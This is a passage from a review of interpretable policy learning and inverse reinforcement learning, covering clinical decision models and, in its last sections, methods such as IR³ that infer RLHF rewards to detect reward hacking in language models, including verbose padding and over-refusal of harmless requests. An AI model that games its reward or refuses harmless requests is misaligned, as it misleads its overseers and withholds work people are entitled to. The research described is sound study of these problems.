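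The history number m comes from the previous visit. Besides its action probabilities, each leaf holds a short list of such numbers (eight in the ADNI model), which become inputs to the same tree at the next visit. Each leaf also holds a prediction of what the doctor will observe next, which Pace and colleagues present as the doctor's expectation. They train this prediction partly to match what happened next and partly to lead to the same actions as the real observations. As in INTERPOLE, the real course of the disease therefore affects the estimate of what the doctor was thinking.

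During training, the computer starts with a very small tree, splits one leaf into two, and retrains that part. It keeps the split if predictions improve on patients held back from training, and otherwise undoes it. Once no split helps, it retrains the whole tree and removes branches that patients rarely reach. The ADNI trees averaged just over three levels deep.

A tree in which every fork combines all the inputs is still hard to read, so Pace and colleagues simplify it after training. First they absorb the history term into the constant. Then they keep only the observation with the largest weight and turn the gate into a yes-or-no question. For a patient with m = 0, the gate above becomes "Is the rating above 0.5?" For one with m = −0.5, it becomes "Is the rating above 0.75?" Each patient gets a slightly different tree at each visit, and the reader can see how the thresholds change. Pace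 and colleagues call these trees axis-aligned because each question concerns one measurement.

The simplified tree can disagree with the original soft tree. The patient with a rating of 0.45 and a small hippocampus probably goes right in the soft tree but left in the simplified one, which no longer uses hippocampus size. On ADNI, the simplest form of simplification reduced the share of correctly predicted actions from 77.6% to 74.7%. Pace and colleagues also found that penalising large weights during training makes the two trees more alike.

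The tree they obtained for ADNI resembles published guidelines, in that doctors keep ordering scans until they confirm a diagnosis and then stop. A patient who arrives with severe symptoms and a small hippocampus gets no further scans. One with a small hippocampus but milder symptoms gets another scan to monitor the disease.

Pace and colleagues used this tree to run an audit. In 8.4% of visits, the model gave a scan at least a 90% probability, but the doctor didn't order one. They estimate that 6.7% of patients were investigated late, based on later scans that appeared to correct such omissions. They call this comparable to the 6.5% in the earlier audit, but the definitions differ and both audits use the same database, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Similar totals also don't show that the methods identified the same people.

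### What remains hard to read

Pace and colleagues' objection to INTERPOLE's step from observations to beliefs is weak in the example of the two doctors, where the step was a short multiplication. It is stronger for the ADNI model, which has 36 probabilities for symptom ratings and scan results, one for each of 12 combinations under each of three conditions. Another 18 numbers describe how patients move between conditions. The belief triangle shows that a visit moved the doctor's belief towards dementia, but a reader would need these numbers to work out why.

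Pace and colleagues also object that INTERPOLE's regions cannot be discontinuous. Doctors order few scans for healthy patients, many for patients with mild cognitive impairment, and few again once they have diagnosed dementia. Pace and colleagues argue that INTERPOLE cannot account for this last reduction, because the beliefs that lead to no scan would have to form two separate regions.

This objection seems too strong for ADNI. With three conditions, a single straight line can cut off the triangle's corner for mild cognitive impairment, leaving the other two corners in one continuous no-scan region. If the fitted policy misses the pattern, there must be some other reason. The objection does hold with only two conditions. Suppose a doctor tests when the belief in sickness is between 31% and 69%, and the records show only whether there was a test. The beliefs that lead to no test are then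 at both ends of the scale, but a model with two means has only one threshold. Recording "treat" and "declare healthy" as separate actions solves the problem, since each then has its own mean.

Some rules don't depend on beliefs about the patient's condition. Pace and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats anyone with a positive test at the current visit or either of the previous two, and INTERPOLE did not recover this rule.

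POETREE also has an obscure step, its history numbers, which Pace and colleagues acknowledge may not be interpretable. A reviewer can see that a patient's threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 between visits, but the reason is encoded in a number with no medical meaning. INTERPOLE at least summarises the past in terms a doctor would recognise, such as a 60% probability of dementia.

### Readable rules from a black box

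Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, add another complaint about POETREE. A patient's history can shift the constant at each fork, but it can't change how much weight each measurement gets. (A big enough shift can still send patients down a different branch, where the tree asks about different things.) Their own method, CPR, lets history change all the weights. A neural network reads the record up to the previous visit and produces a set of weights θ, and a simple formula then applies them to today's measurements x:

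probability of the action = σ(θ · x)

This is logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, but with new weights for each patient at each visit.

Deuschel and colleagues tried the method on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 patients in intensive care, using seven measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. On the first day there is no history, so the weights are the same for everyone. After that the weights fall into two groups, depending almost entirely on whether the patient had antibiotics at the previous step. Patients who had them are likely to continue, but a high level of creatinine, which can be a sign of kidney trouble, makes this less likely. They take this to mean that doctors have turned their attention from the infection to the side effects of the drugs.

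That reading is sensible, since antibiotics can harm the kidneys, but the evidence for some of the details is weak. One of their examples of doctors stopping antibiotics because of creatinine comes from a subgroup with only seven observations in the training data. They also found that high potassium is associated with starting antibiotics, and explained this by noting that low sodium is a known marker of infection. That explanation is about a different electrolyte, which illustrates how easy it is to rationalize a weight once it is readable.

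For a single decision, CPR can show how much today's creatinine result, for example, counted against antibiotics. But it can't show why creatinine had that weight today, because a neural network produces the weight. Deuschel and colleagues offer a second version, which they describe as globally interpretable, in which each past observation makes a separate contribution to the total and the size of each contribution is visible. Neural networks still set the weights, though, using whatever came earlier in the record, so an early observation can also affect the decision by changing the weights on later ones.

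Some recent work on imitating doctors doesn't aim for a readable policy. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) modelled the care of 78 children on machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs. A person couldn't read any of their three models as a policy, but the paper does provide small, readable decision trees that describe where each model disagrees with the clinicians.

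Their data also show that the actions themselves can be uncertain. The records didn't include the clinicians' interventions, so the researchers inferred them from changes in four readings, three of which measure gases in the patient's blood. If a child's blood oxygen rises sharply within an hour, the method records that a clinician acted to raise it, although the child may have been getting better anyway.

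### Ordinary trees, and recommendations based on them

The simplest way to get a readable summary of the past is to write it by hand. In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) compared learned and handwritten summaries on four medical datasets, including ADNI. The handwritten summaries combined the current measurements, the last treatment and running totals of earlier measurements and treatments. With these, ordinary decision trees and logistic regression predicted treatment almost as well as neural networks, and adding more of the recent past made little difference.

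A model can predict treatment well from the previous treatment alone without explaining anything. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis, for example, usually stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so such a model is nearly always right. It is more interesting to know why a doctor changes the drug. A decision tree that predicted these changes almost as well as the best model needed about 30 leaves. Matsson and colleagues think this may be too many for a person to understand as a whole, although the path to any single decision is still fairly short. They also note that ADNI scans are hard to predict with any method, perhaps because institutions and doctors differ in their habits. Such differences would be another reason for caution about audits that compare every decision with a single typical policy.

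Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, account for the influence of the previous treatment by fitting separate trees. One tree predicts whether the doctor will change the treatment, and a second predicts the new treatment if there is a change. Suppose the first tree gives a 20% chance of a change, and the second gives the current drug 25%, drug A 45% and drug B 30%. A change rules out the current drug, so the probabilities for A and B become 60% and 40% after rescaling. The patient then has an 80% chance of staying on the current drug, 12% of moving to A and 8% of moving to B. They use a third tree for the first treatment decision, which follows different patterns.

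They fitted these trees to 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. For a large group of patients, the chance of a change at any visit was below 7%. Changes were more common among patients taking no antirheumatic drug or only a conventional one, especially those with more active disease. The second tree shows which treatment patients tend to receive next. For example, those who had been taking no drug most often started a TNF inhibitor (a common type of biologic drug) on its own.

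The researchers then turn the description into advice. For each group of similar patients in the tree, they recommend the treatment that doctors chose most often. A doctor can read the recommendation and see which patients it applies to. The researchers hope that following the majority will draw on the doctors' collective experience and reduce arbitrary variation between them. The majority can be wrong, and the researchers don't claim that the resulting policy is the best possible.

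They estimated how well patients would do under the recommended policy by using past patients whose treatment happened to match it, giving more weight to those whose treatment had been less likely. For rheumatoid arthritis, the estimated result was about 1.8 points better than current practice on an index of disease activity, where 10 points is the upper limit for low activity. The estimate assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

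This kind of estimate works only if the new policy stays close to what doctors already do. For the arthritis policy, the weighted data were equivalent to data from about 406 ordinary patients. For policies from reinforcement learning, which can depart much further from current practice, they were equivalent to data from between 3 and 7. In a second dataset, on sepsis, a policy that picked treatments at random had the highest estimated value, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients.

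The trees contain no reward function, but the researchers needed one to compare the recommended policy with current practice. They defined a good result as low disease activity for arthritis and survival for sepsis.

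## The case for explaining behaviour by its reward function

One study modelled arthritis treatment with decision trees but had to add a reward function at the end, because a record of what doctors usually do contains no standard for judging it. Defenders of task-level explanations can argue from this example that a policy describes when an agent acts, but the reader may still want to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

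### Why the boundary is where it is

If a reviewer asks why the doctor in the running example treats at 69% instead of testing further, the action-level explanation can only repeat the rule. The reward function gives a reason, which is that the penalty for the extra tests would slightly exceed the penalty for the mistakes they prevented. A reviewer who disagrees can dispute the penalty for a mistake.

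*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) makes this case for medicine, arguing that imitation learning without a reward function cannot fully uncover the trade-offs behind an expert's actions. Three of its four authors (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar) also wrote *Explaining by Imitating*, and both papers appeared at the same conference in 2021. Evidently, one can think that rewards explain a doctor's priorities well but individual actions poorly.

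The reason depends on the assumption that the doctor weighs tests against mistakes. A doctor who stops at a lead of two out of habit, or to follow a protocol, has the same boundary, so an analyst using IRL would infer the same penalty of about 50. The priorities one would infer from the thresholds of the health professionals in Rwanda contradict the ones they reported, which is a reason for caution.

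### Short rewards and long policies

Ng and Russell gave a different argument, that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." (quoted in The Gradient). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list much the same claim as a "presupposition" of learning from experts through IRL. That word seems right, because whether the claim holds depends on the task.

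For the doctor, it gains nothing. The reward function has two numbers in it, the cost of a test and the cost of a mistake, and the policy has two thresholds. But suppose the doctor can order only a limited number of tests. With two or more left, the best policy is the same as before. With one left, the doctor should stop at a lead of one, or 60%, because a single contrary result would only bring the belief back to 50% and could not make the opposite decision better. The policy now needs a second pair of thresholds, while the reward function hasn't changed. In a maze the difference can be enormous. A policy has to give a direction for every square, and the reward function may only have to single out the exit. (In an empty room, "head for the top right corner" is as short as any reward.)

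In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) also say that rewards are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise them. They cite a founding paper of complexity theory and a letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, presumably because a solution can be much easier to check than to find. The rules of Sudoku, for example, fit into a sentence or two, but a good method for solving the puzzles takes longer to describe. However, someone who knows only the rules can't predict which number a solver will write next. Similarly, a reward function is short partly because it leaves the reader to work out how to maximise it.

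Ng and Russell's line is also only about defining a task, and on that point Hüyük and colleagues have no quarrel with them.

### Goals in everyday explanation

People explain one another by goals all the time, which may make a reward function a more natural explanation than a table of thresholds. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer does something like IRL. The observer assumes that other people act fairly efficiently to get what they want, and works backwards using Bayes' rule:

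P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first factor on the right comes from planning. For each possible goal, the observer works out which actions would reach it efficiently and assumes that the agent usually, but not always, takes them. The second factor is how likely the goal was before the observer saw the agent act.

To test this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a grid with a wall and three marked places, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each place. In some versions, the wall had a gap that gave a short cut to B. Suppose an alien heading for A would go round the wall 60% of the time, and one heading for B only 30% of the time. If A and B were equally likely initially, an alien that goes round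 the wall is twice as likely to be heading for A as for B. In the real experiment, people who saw the alien go round also rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its last few moves fitted either destination.

A model in which goals occasionally change had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. But a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards, did almost as well as the changing-goal model, with correlations of 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. In the first experiment, the advantage of inverse planning came mostly from a small group of cases like the one with the gap, where the latest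 moves were ambiguous and the earlier route was informative.

These results fit the view that people readily infer goals from actions. They are weaker evidence that people prefer goals as explanations, since participants were told that the aliens were moving towards goals and only had to work out which ones. The goals were also places on a map, and "it wants to get to B" is very different from "it considers a mistake fifty times as bad as a test", even though both are reward functions.

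A reader who is given a reward function has to work out which actions follow from it. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do in new situations. The 2009 version works out the likely actions under each goal and weights them by how probable the goal is. This requires planning, which is easy in a small grid where everything is visible and the best plan is the shortest path. Planning is harder for a doctor, so several groups have tried to write rewards in a form that makes their connection to actions easier to see.

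### Weights on what would happen next

Bica and colleagues write the reward for an action as a weighted sum of what would probably happen if the doctor took it. For a cancer patient with a history h, the reward for action a could be

R(h, a) = w₁ × (expected tumour size after a) + w₂ × (expected side effects after a)

Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants less of each outcome. Their relative size shows how aggressively the doctor treats. Suppose both outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, and two doctors have weights that Bica and colleagues used in their simulations.

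| | Expected tumour size | Expected side effects | Reward for a doctor with weights −0.7 and −0.3 | Reward for a doctor with weights −0.3 and −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.36 |

The first doctor cares more about the tumour and gets a higher reward from treating, while the second gets a higher reward from waiting. This kind of reward function helps explain a single decision because it shows what each doctor stood to gain or lose from each option.

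However, the table covers only the next step, and the critics' objection applies again once the doctor looks further ahead. Suppose the tumour grows if the doctor waits, and the following step's reward is −0.55, compared with −0.40 after treatment. Over the two steps, the second doctor gets −0.84 by treating and −0.91 by waiting, and should treat after all. Bica and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for their hospital data, so later steps counted almost as much as the first. To work out an action from the weights, a reader would have to add up consequences over the whole course of treatment.

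The computer has to do the same thing to find the weights. It starts with random weights and trains a neural network to find the best policy for them. It then estimates the total amount of each outcome that patients would experience under that policy, compares these totals with those in the doctors' records, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps until the totals nearly match or it has completed 50 rounds.

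Nobody can test these candidate policies on patients, so a separate network predicts what would have happened under treatments they didn't get. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, which can make a helpful drug look harmful in a naive forecast. The network corrects for this, on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

But the forecasts are the analyst's, so a doctor's mistaken beliefs are still a problem. If a doctor overrates a drug, the method would attribute the extra prescriptions to a stronger dislike of tumours. Bica and colleagues say that they are describing how doctors effectively behave, and that the doctors need not have made any such calculation.

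In simulations with 10,000 patients, their method came closest to recovering the true weights of −0.3 and −0.7. A version that used only the patient's current condition failed. The policy from their method matched the simulated doctor's action 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the best alternative.

They then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which Bica and colleagues consider consistent with medical guidelines. They explain that fever and a high white cell count suggest a dangerous infection. The doctors presumably want to cure the infection and watch the temperature as a sign of it, but the weights, taken literally, mean that doctors give antibiotics mainly to bring down temperatures. Weights like these can't distinguish something a doctor wants from something a doctor uses as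 evidence, which is a problem for a method recommended because it reveals purposes.

On the hospital data, the method's neural network, which had learned to maximise the reward, matched 83% of the doctors' actions, while the next best method matched 78%. Bica and colleagues present this as a check that the explanation doesn't reduce accuracy. But they didn't ask any readers to predict a doctor's decisions from the reward's weights, so the paper doesn't show how well a person could do.

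### Rewards written as code

Sapora and colleagues' method, GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code), uses a language model to write the reward function as a Python program. It needs a few recordings of an expert doing a task and some recordings of failed or random behaviour.

The language model first looks at the recordings and writes a set of candidate programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number. The computer gives each program a fitness score:

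fitness = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

where

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

Here r(s) is the reward the program gives to state s, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of the action taken there. If that probability is 0.5, a reward of 3 makes D about 98%, and a reward of −3 makes it about 9%. Fitness is therefore high when a program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.

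An evolutionary search then improves the programs. The computer picks some of them, favouring those with higher fitness, and shows the language model their code along with states they scored badly. The language model rewrites the code to fix the errors, and the best programs survive into the next round. The computer can also train an agent to maximise the best reward found so far. It then adds the agent's behaviour to the bad examples, which helps expose loopholes, and resumes the search.

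The researchers tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They gave it eight expert recordings per task. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others with GAIL, an older method in which a neural network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. GAIL had 2,000 recordings per task.

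| BabyAI task | Success with the true reward | Success with GRACE | Success with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door whose colour matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Move two balls into each other's rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE also did well on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, a humanoid, its best average score was 5,921, while GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 recordings. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. Each robot task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

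Some of the reward code is easy to follow. The reward program for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for having the timer tab open, up to 0.7 more for the share of the digits entered correctly, and 100 when the display matches the requested time. If the request is for five minutes, the agent has to press 5, 0 and 0. The first key raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.43, the second raises it to 0.67, and the third raises it to 100. A reader can predict the next key from this, and can see that the timer doesn't have to be running for the agent to get the full reward.

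Code also makes some errors easy to find. GRACE often proposed a reward for the two-door task that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In the two-ball task, its reward sometimes checked whether the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, but not where. Someone who knows the task could spot either mistake by reading the program, and Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant bad example is enough to fix them.

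The program for a one-legged robot called Hopper is much less helpful. It adds and subtracts multiples of "feature 0", "feature 5" and so on, which a reader would have to look up in the simulator's documentation. Its comments justify the terms by noting that expert states usually have negative values for some features and positive values for others. This follows from the fitness score, which favours any program that separates the expert's states from the others, whether or not the program captures what the expert was trying to do.

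One of the comments is also wrong. It describes a strong bonus for the robot when feature 0 is negative, but the line of code subtracts from the reward in that case. Together, the terms that involve feature 0 reduce the reward by 2.5 points when the feature is −1 and by 2 points when it is +1. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for Hopper still scored almost as well as agents trained on the true reward (about 2,140 and 2,210), so good performance doesn't guarantee that the comments describe the code correctly.

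Readable code doesn't remove the need for planning either. Sapora and colleagues trained agents to get behaviour from their rewards, and measured success in BabyAI after ten million environment steps. Even the true reward can be a bad guide to what a trained agent will do. In the task with two balls, anyone who read the true reward would expect the agent to put each ball in the right room, but no trained agent ever did. Sapora and colleagues call the rewards "inherently interpretable", but they report no test in which people read the code and predicted an agent's behaviour.

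### Rewards for progress

The timer program is easy to act on because it rewards progress as well as success. Rewarding progress is called *shaping*, and it also helps agents learn. When GRACE's reward for the task with two doors was correct but had too little shaping, the agent got stuck. It learned the task after the researchers told the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path.

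But shaping can also hide the purpose. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove it before anyone looks at the reward. They use a standard result about *potential shaping*, in which one chooses any function Φ of the state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up the discounted rewards along a path cancels every Φ term except the one at the starting state. The agent can't affect where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

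The reward can look very different afterwards. Suppose the original reward is 0 everywhere except at a goal, Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 0.9. Moving from three steps away to two now gives 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, while staying put gives 0.3 and moving a step further away gives −0.6. The numbers are different at other distances, and a reader who saw the full table might not guess that the agent's only goal is to reach one square.

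Jenner and Gleave reverse this by searching for the Φ that makes the reward as simple as possible. They tried two measures of simplicity, one favouring rewards that are mostly close to zero and the other favouring rewards that change little from one step to the next. In a 10-by-10 grid, they disguised a simple reward with several kinds of shaping, including random numbers, and recovered something close to the original each time.

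In the grid, rewards learned from expert demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of behaviours were still difficult to read after the same treatment. The treatment worked better on the learned reward for a simulated car that has to climb a hill, though some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave conclude that this noise is probably real error in the learned reward. They judged readability from their own inspection of the plots, and the paper reports no experiment with other readers.

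Another argument for inspecting a reward function instead of the resulting policy is practical. Training a policy can be expensive, and if the policy behaves badly, an engineer can't tell whether the reward or the training caused the problem.

Shaping can make an explanation by rewards very similar to one by actions. Let Φ(s) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. The expected shaped reward is then 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. For the doctor after one positive result, testing again scores 0 and treating at once scores −1.8, because its expected cost is 1.8 higher. A reader can see what the doctor should do without doing any planning. But the designer had to solve the planning problem to write this reward, and it is as long and detailed as a policy. The original reward has only two numbers and makes the purpose clearer,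 but the reader has to do the planning.

### Asking a reward function for its reasons

A reward function can also assign the right values based on the wrong features. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs. The car could learn a reward for stopping for pedestrians and for dogs, or one for stopping only for pedestrians with dogs. Both fit the data if no dog ever crossed the road alone, but only the first would make the car stop for a stray dog.

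Mahmud and colleagues' method, REVEALE, shows a human tester how much each feature of a situation contributes to the reward. A tester who sees that "dog" has almost no weight of its own can object before the car encounters a stray dog. The computer then offers an explanation based on another reward that fits the data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The computer discards the rewards that disagree with this choice and repeats the process until a reward passes every test. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, each choice between two random explanations rules out half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven choices would rule out more than 99%. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be random in practice.

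They tested the method in five small simulated worlds. In one, an agent has to avoid lava that never appeared in its training data. The average reward was −7.72 with ordinary IRL and −2.50, the best possible, with REVEALE. The form of the explanation mattered a lot. One version showed only the size of each feature's contribution, but not whether it was good or bad. In the world with dogs, this version lowered the average reward from −4.19 to −15.6, because it showed that dogs were important but not that the car should avoid them.

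Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and their mathematical results assume a tester who always ranks the explanations correctly. The tester judges whether the reward counts the right things. The paper doesn't test whether the tester can predict what the car will do, which would again require planning.

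## Inferring rewards to explain language models

A small decision tree can summarise how doctors order brain scans, but not a large language model's policy, which has to cover anything a user might type. With 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to choose from, even a 20-token reply has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. Several groups have therefore tried the reward-based approach, inferring what a model's training rewarded from what it writes.

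Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to *reward hacking*, where the language model gets high scores without giving better answers, for instance by writing very long ones. Outsiders rarely have access to the reward model, and it is usually a neural network that would be hard to interpret anyway.

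### When one response is the whole episode

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats each exchange as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the situation, the complete response is the action, and the episode then ends. This removes much of the planning that the argument about indirectness depends on. A reader who knows the rewards of two responses can see at once which one training favoured.

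The reader still can't tell which response is more likely, because RLHF usually penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If π₀ is the baseline model and π_E the fine-tuned one, the ideal result of training for a prompt x and response y is

π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and there are only three possible responses.

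| Response | Baseline probability | Reward | Baseline × exp(reward) | Fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Answer with caveats | 30% | 1 | 0.82 | 38% |
| Long answer with caveats | 10% | 2 | 0.74 | 34% |

The long answer has the highest reward but isn't the most likely response, because the baseline model seldom wrote it. The reward explains only how fine-tuning changed the baseline model's behaviour.

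Rearranging the formula gives R = β log(π_E/π₀) + β log Z. Apart from the last term, which is the same for every response to a prompt, the reward measures how much more likely fine-tuning made each response. This nearly describes the policy, or at least how fine-tuning changed it. So the line between task-level and action-level explanations is less sharp here than it was for the doctor.

### How IR³ infers the reward

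*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to infer a reward from responses. The method needs only samples from the baseline and fine-tuned models. The obstacle is Z, a sum of 10⁹⁴ terms, which is too many for any computer to add up.

They avoid it by training a neural network, the scorer, to give each candidate response a reward and pick out the one from the fine-tuned model. For each prompt, the candidates are a mix of one response from the fine-tuned model and K responses from the baseline (they settled on K = 4).

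To see why Z cancels, measure rewards in units of β, so that β disappears. If candidate i came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the baseline, the probability of getting exactly these candidates is

π_E(yᵢ) × (product of π₀(yⱼ) over all the other candidates)

Substituting the formula for π_E turns this into

exp(R(yᵢ)) × (product of π₀(yₖ) over all the candidates) / Z

The product now includes candidate i as well, so it is the same whichever candidate came from the fine-tuned model. Z is also the same, because it depends only on the prompt. Every candidate was equally likely to be the odd one out beforehand, so Bayes' rule divides this expression by its sum over all the candidates. The product and Z cancel, leaving

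P(candidate i is the fine-tuned model's) = exp(R(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(yⱼ))

If one candidate has a reward of 2 and the other four have 0, the first has a probability of 7.4/(7.4 + 4), or 65%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the correct candidate more probable. Adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so the rewards rank responses to the same prompt but aren't comparable across prompts.

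To test the method, Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones and agreed with them on 84% to 88% of response pairs. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models to the original fine-tuned ones in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

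Copying the fine-tuned model's responses by ordinary imitation learning gave a win rate of 38.5%, compared with 48.1% for the inferred reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one set of responses over another without a separate reward model, did slightly better, at 49.6%. A good copy therefore didn't require an explicit reward, but Beigi and colleagues wanted one because they could analyse its components.

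### Breaking the reward into features

The scorer has about 98 million parameters, so it is no easier to read than an ordinary reward model. Sapora and colleagues get round this problem by writing rewards as code, but Beigi and colleagues keep the neural network and use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites a long list of internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The scorer's last layer just multiplies its internal numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, so splitting those numbers into features also splits the reward:

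R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is in a response, and ωᵢ is how much reward each unit of activity adds. If the feature for restating the question has a weight of 0.4 and an activity of 3, it contributes 1.2 to the reward.

To find the features responsible for hacking, the researchers need roughly 100 to 500 responses they already know are hacked. They compare each feature's average contribution to the reward in these responses with its usual contribution. Suppose restatement usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but contributes 1.1 in the hacked responses. It is flagged because it is three standard deviations above normal, and the threshold is two. This comparison avoids flagging features such as helpfulness that raise the reward in all responses.

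GPT-4o then names each flagged feature after reading the 100 passages that activate it most. The 22 features flagged for a model that had learned to write long answers covered verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The 19 flagged for a model that refused too many harmless requests covered refusal templates, hedging and phrases about safety.

The total contribution of the flagged features also helps detect new cases of hacking. Across three kinds, it was higher for a random hacked response than for a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The figures were 68% to 72% for the reward the model trained on, and 58% to 79% for simple rules such as checking the length. Beigi and colleagues also claim a precision above 90%, but their table of detection results doesn't include that measure.

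Finally, they retrained the hacked models, either leaving the flagged features out of the reward or subtracting them as a penalty. The table's first column comes from an experiment that trained a model on a flawed reward while the researchers tracked a better one. The other two columns come from the model that refused too much.

| Method | Gap between flawed and better reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
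|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty for length | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, flagged features left out | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| IR³, flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

These results support the explanation better than the features' names do, because changing the features' weights changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. However, the features belong to the scorer, not the language model. They describe how the two models' responses differ, and the language model may produce that difference in some other way. IR³ also needs known examples, so it is unlikely to find a kind of hacking that nobody has thought of.

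### Recovering a known reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, had already tried to reconstruct a training goal from the outputs of two much smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then trained a simple scorer to rate non-toxic text above toxic text. It classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

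This was slightly better than the original classifier, which suggests that the method did not recover it exactly, since a faithful copy would share its mistakes. The researchers had also sorted the training text into toxic and non-toxic, so the scorer could have learned to recognise toxicity without revealing much about what RLHF had taught the language model.

The method failed when the RLHF had gone badly. Accuracy for the smaller model was then about 50%, no better than chance, and training on the resulting reward raised the share of toxic outputs from 12% to 17%. Training on a good inferred reward cut it to 6%. Eight of the good rewards had similar accuracy, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose among the rewards, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants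 to know what a particular model learned.

Bou and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. They start with a broad distribution and update it with five batches of paired responses. The average reward under the final distribution picked out the fine-tuned model's response in 75% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion.

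A model trained on the reward inferred from the first batch alone avoided toxic language by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards inferred from the later batches led to coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the known reward did. A narrower distribution isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate comparison, five rounds of updating produced a far narrower distribution than a single round, with almost the same accuracy on pairs.

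Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, give extra weight to the pairs that are difficult for the scorer or that it gets wrong. The version that best distinguished toxic from non-toxic text matched the known reward poorly. Its distance from that reward was 0.82, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.71 for the standard method it was based on. Their table contradicts their claim that this version came closest. An inferred reward can therefore become better at predicting preferences while becoming a worse account of what the training rewarded.

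### Honesty against kindness

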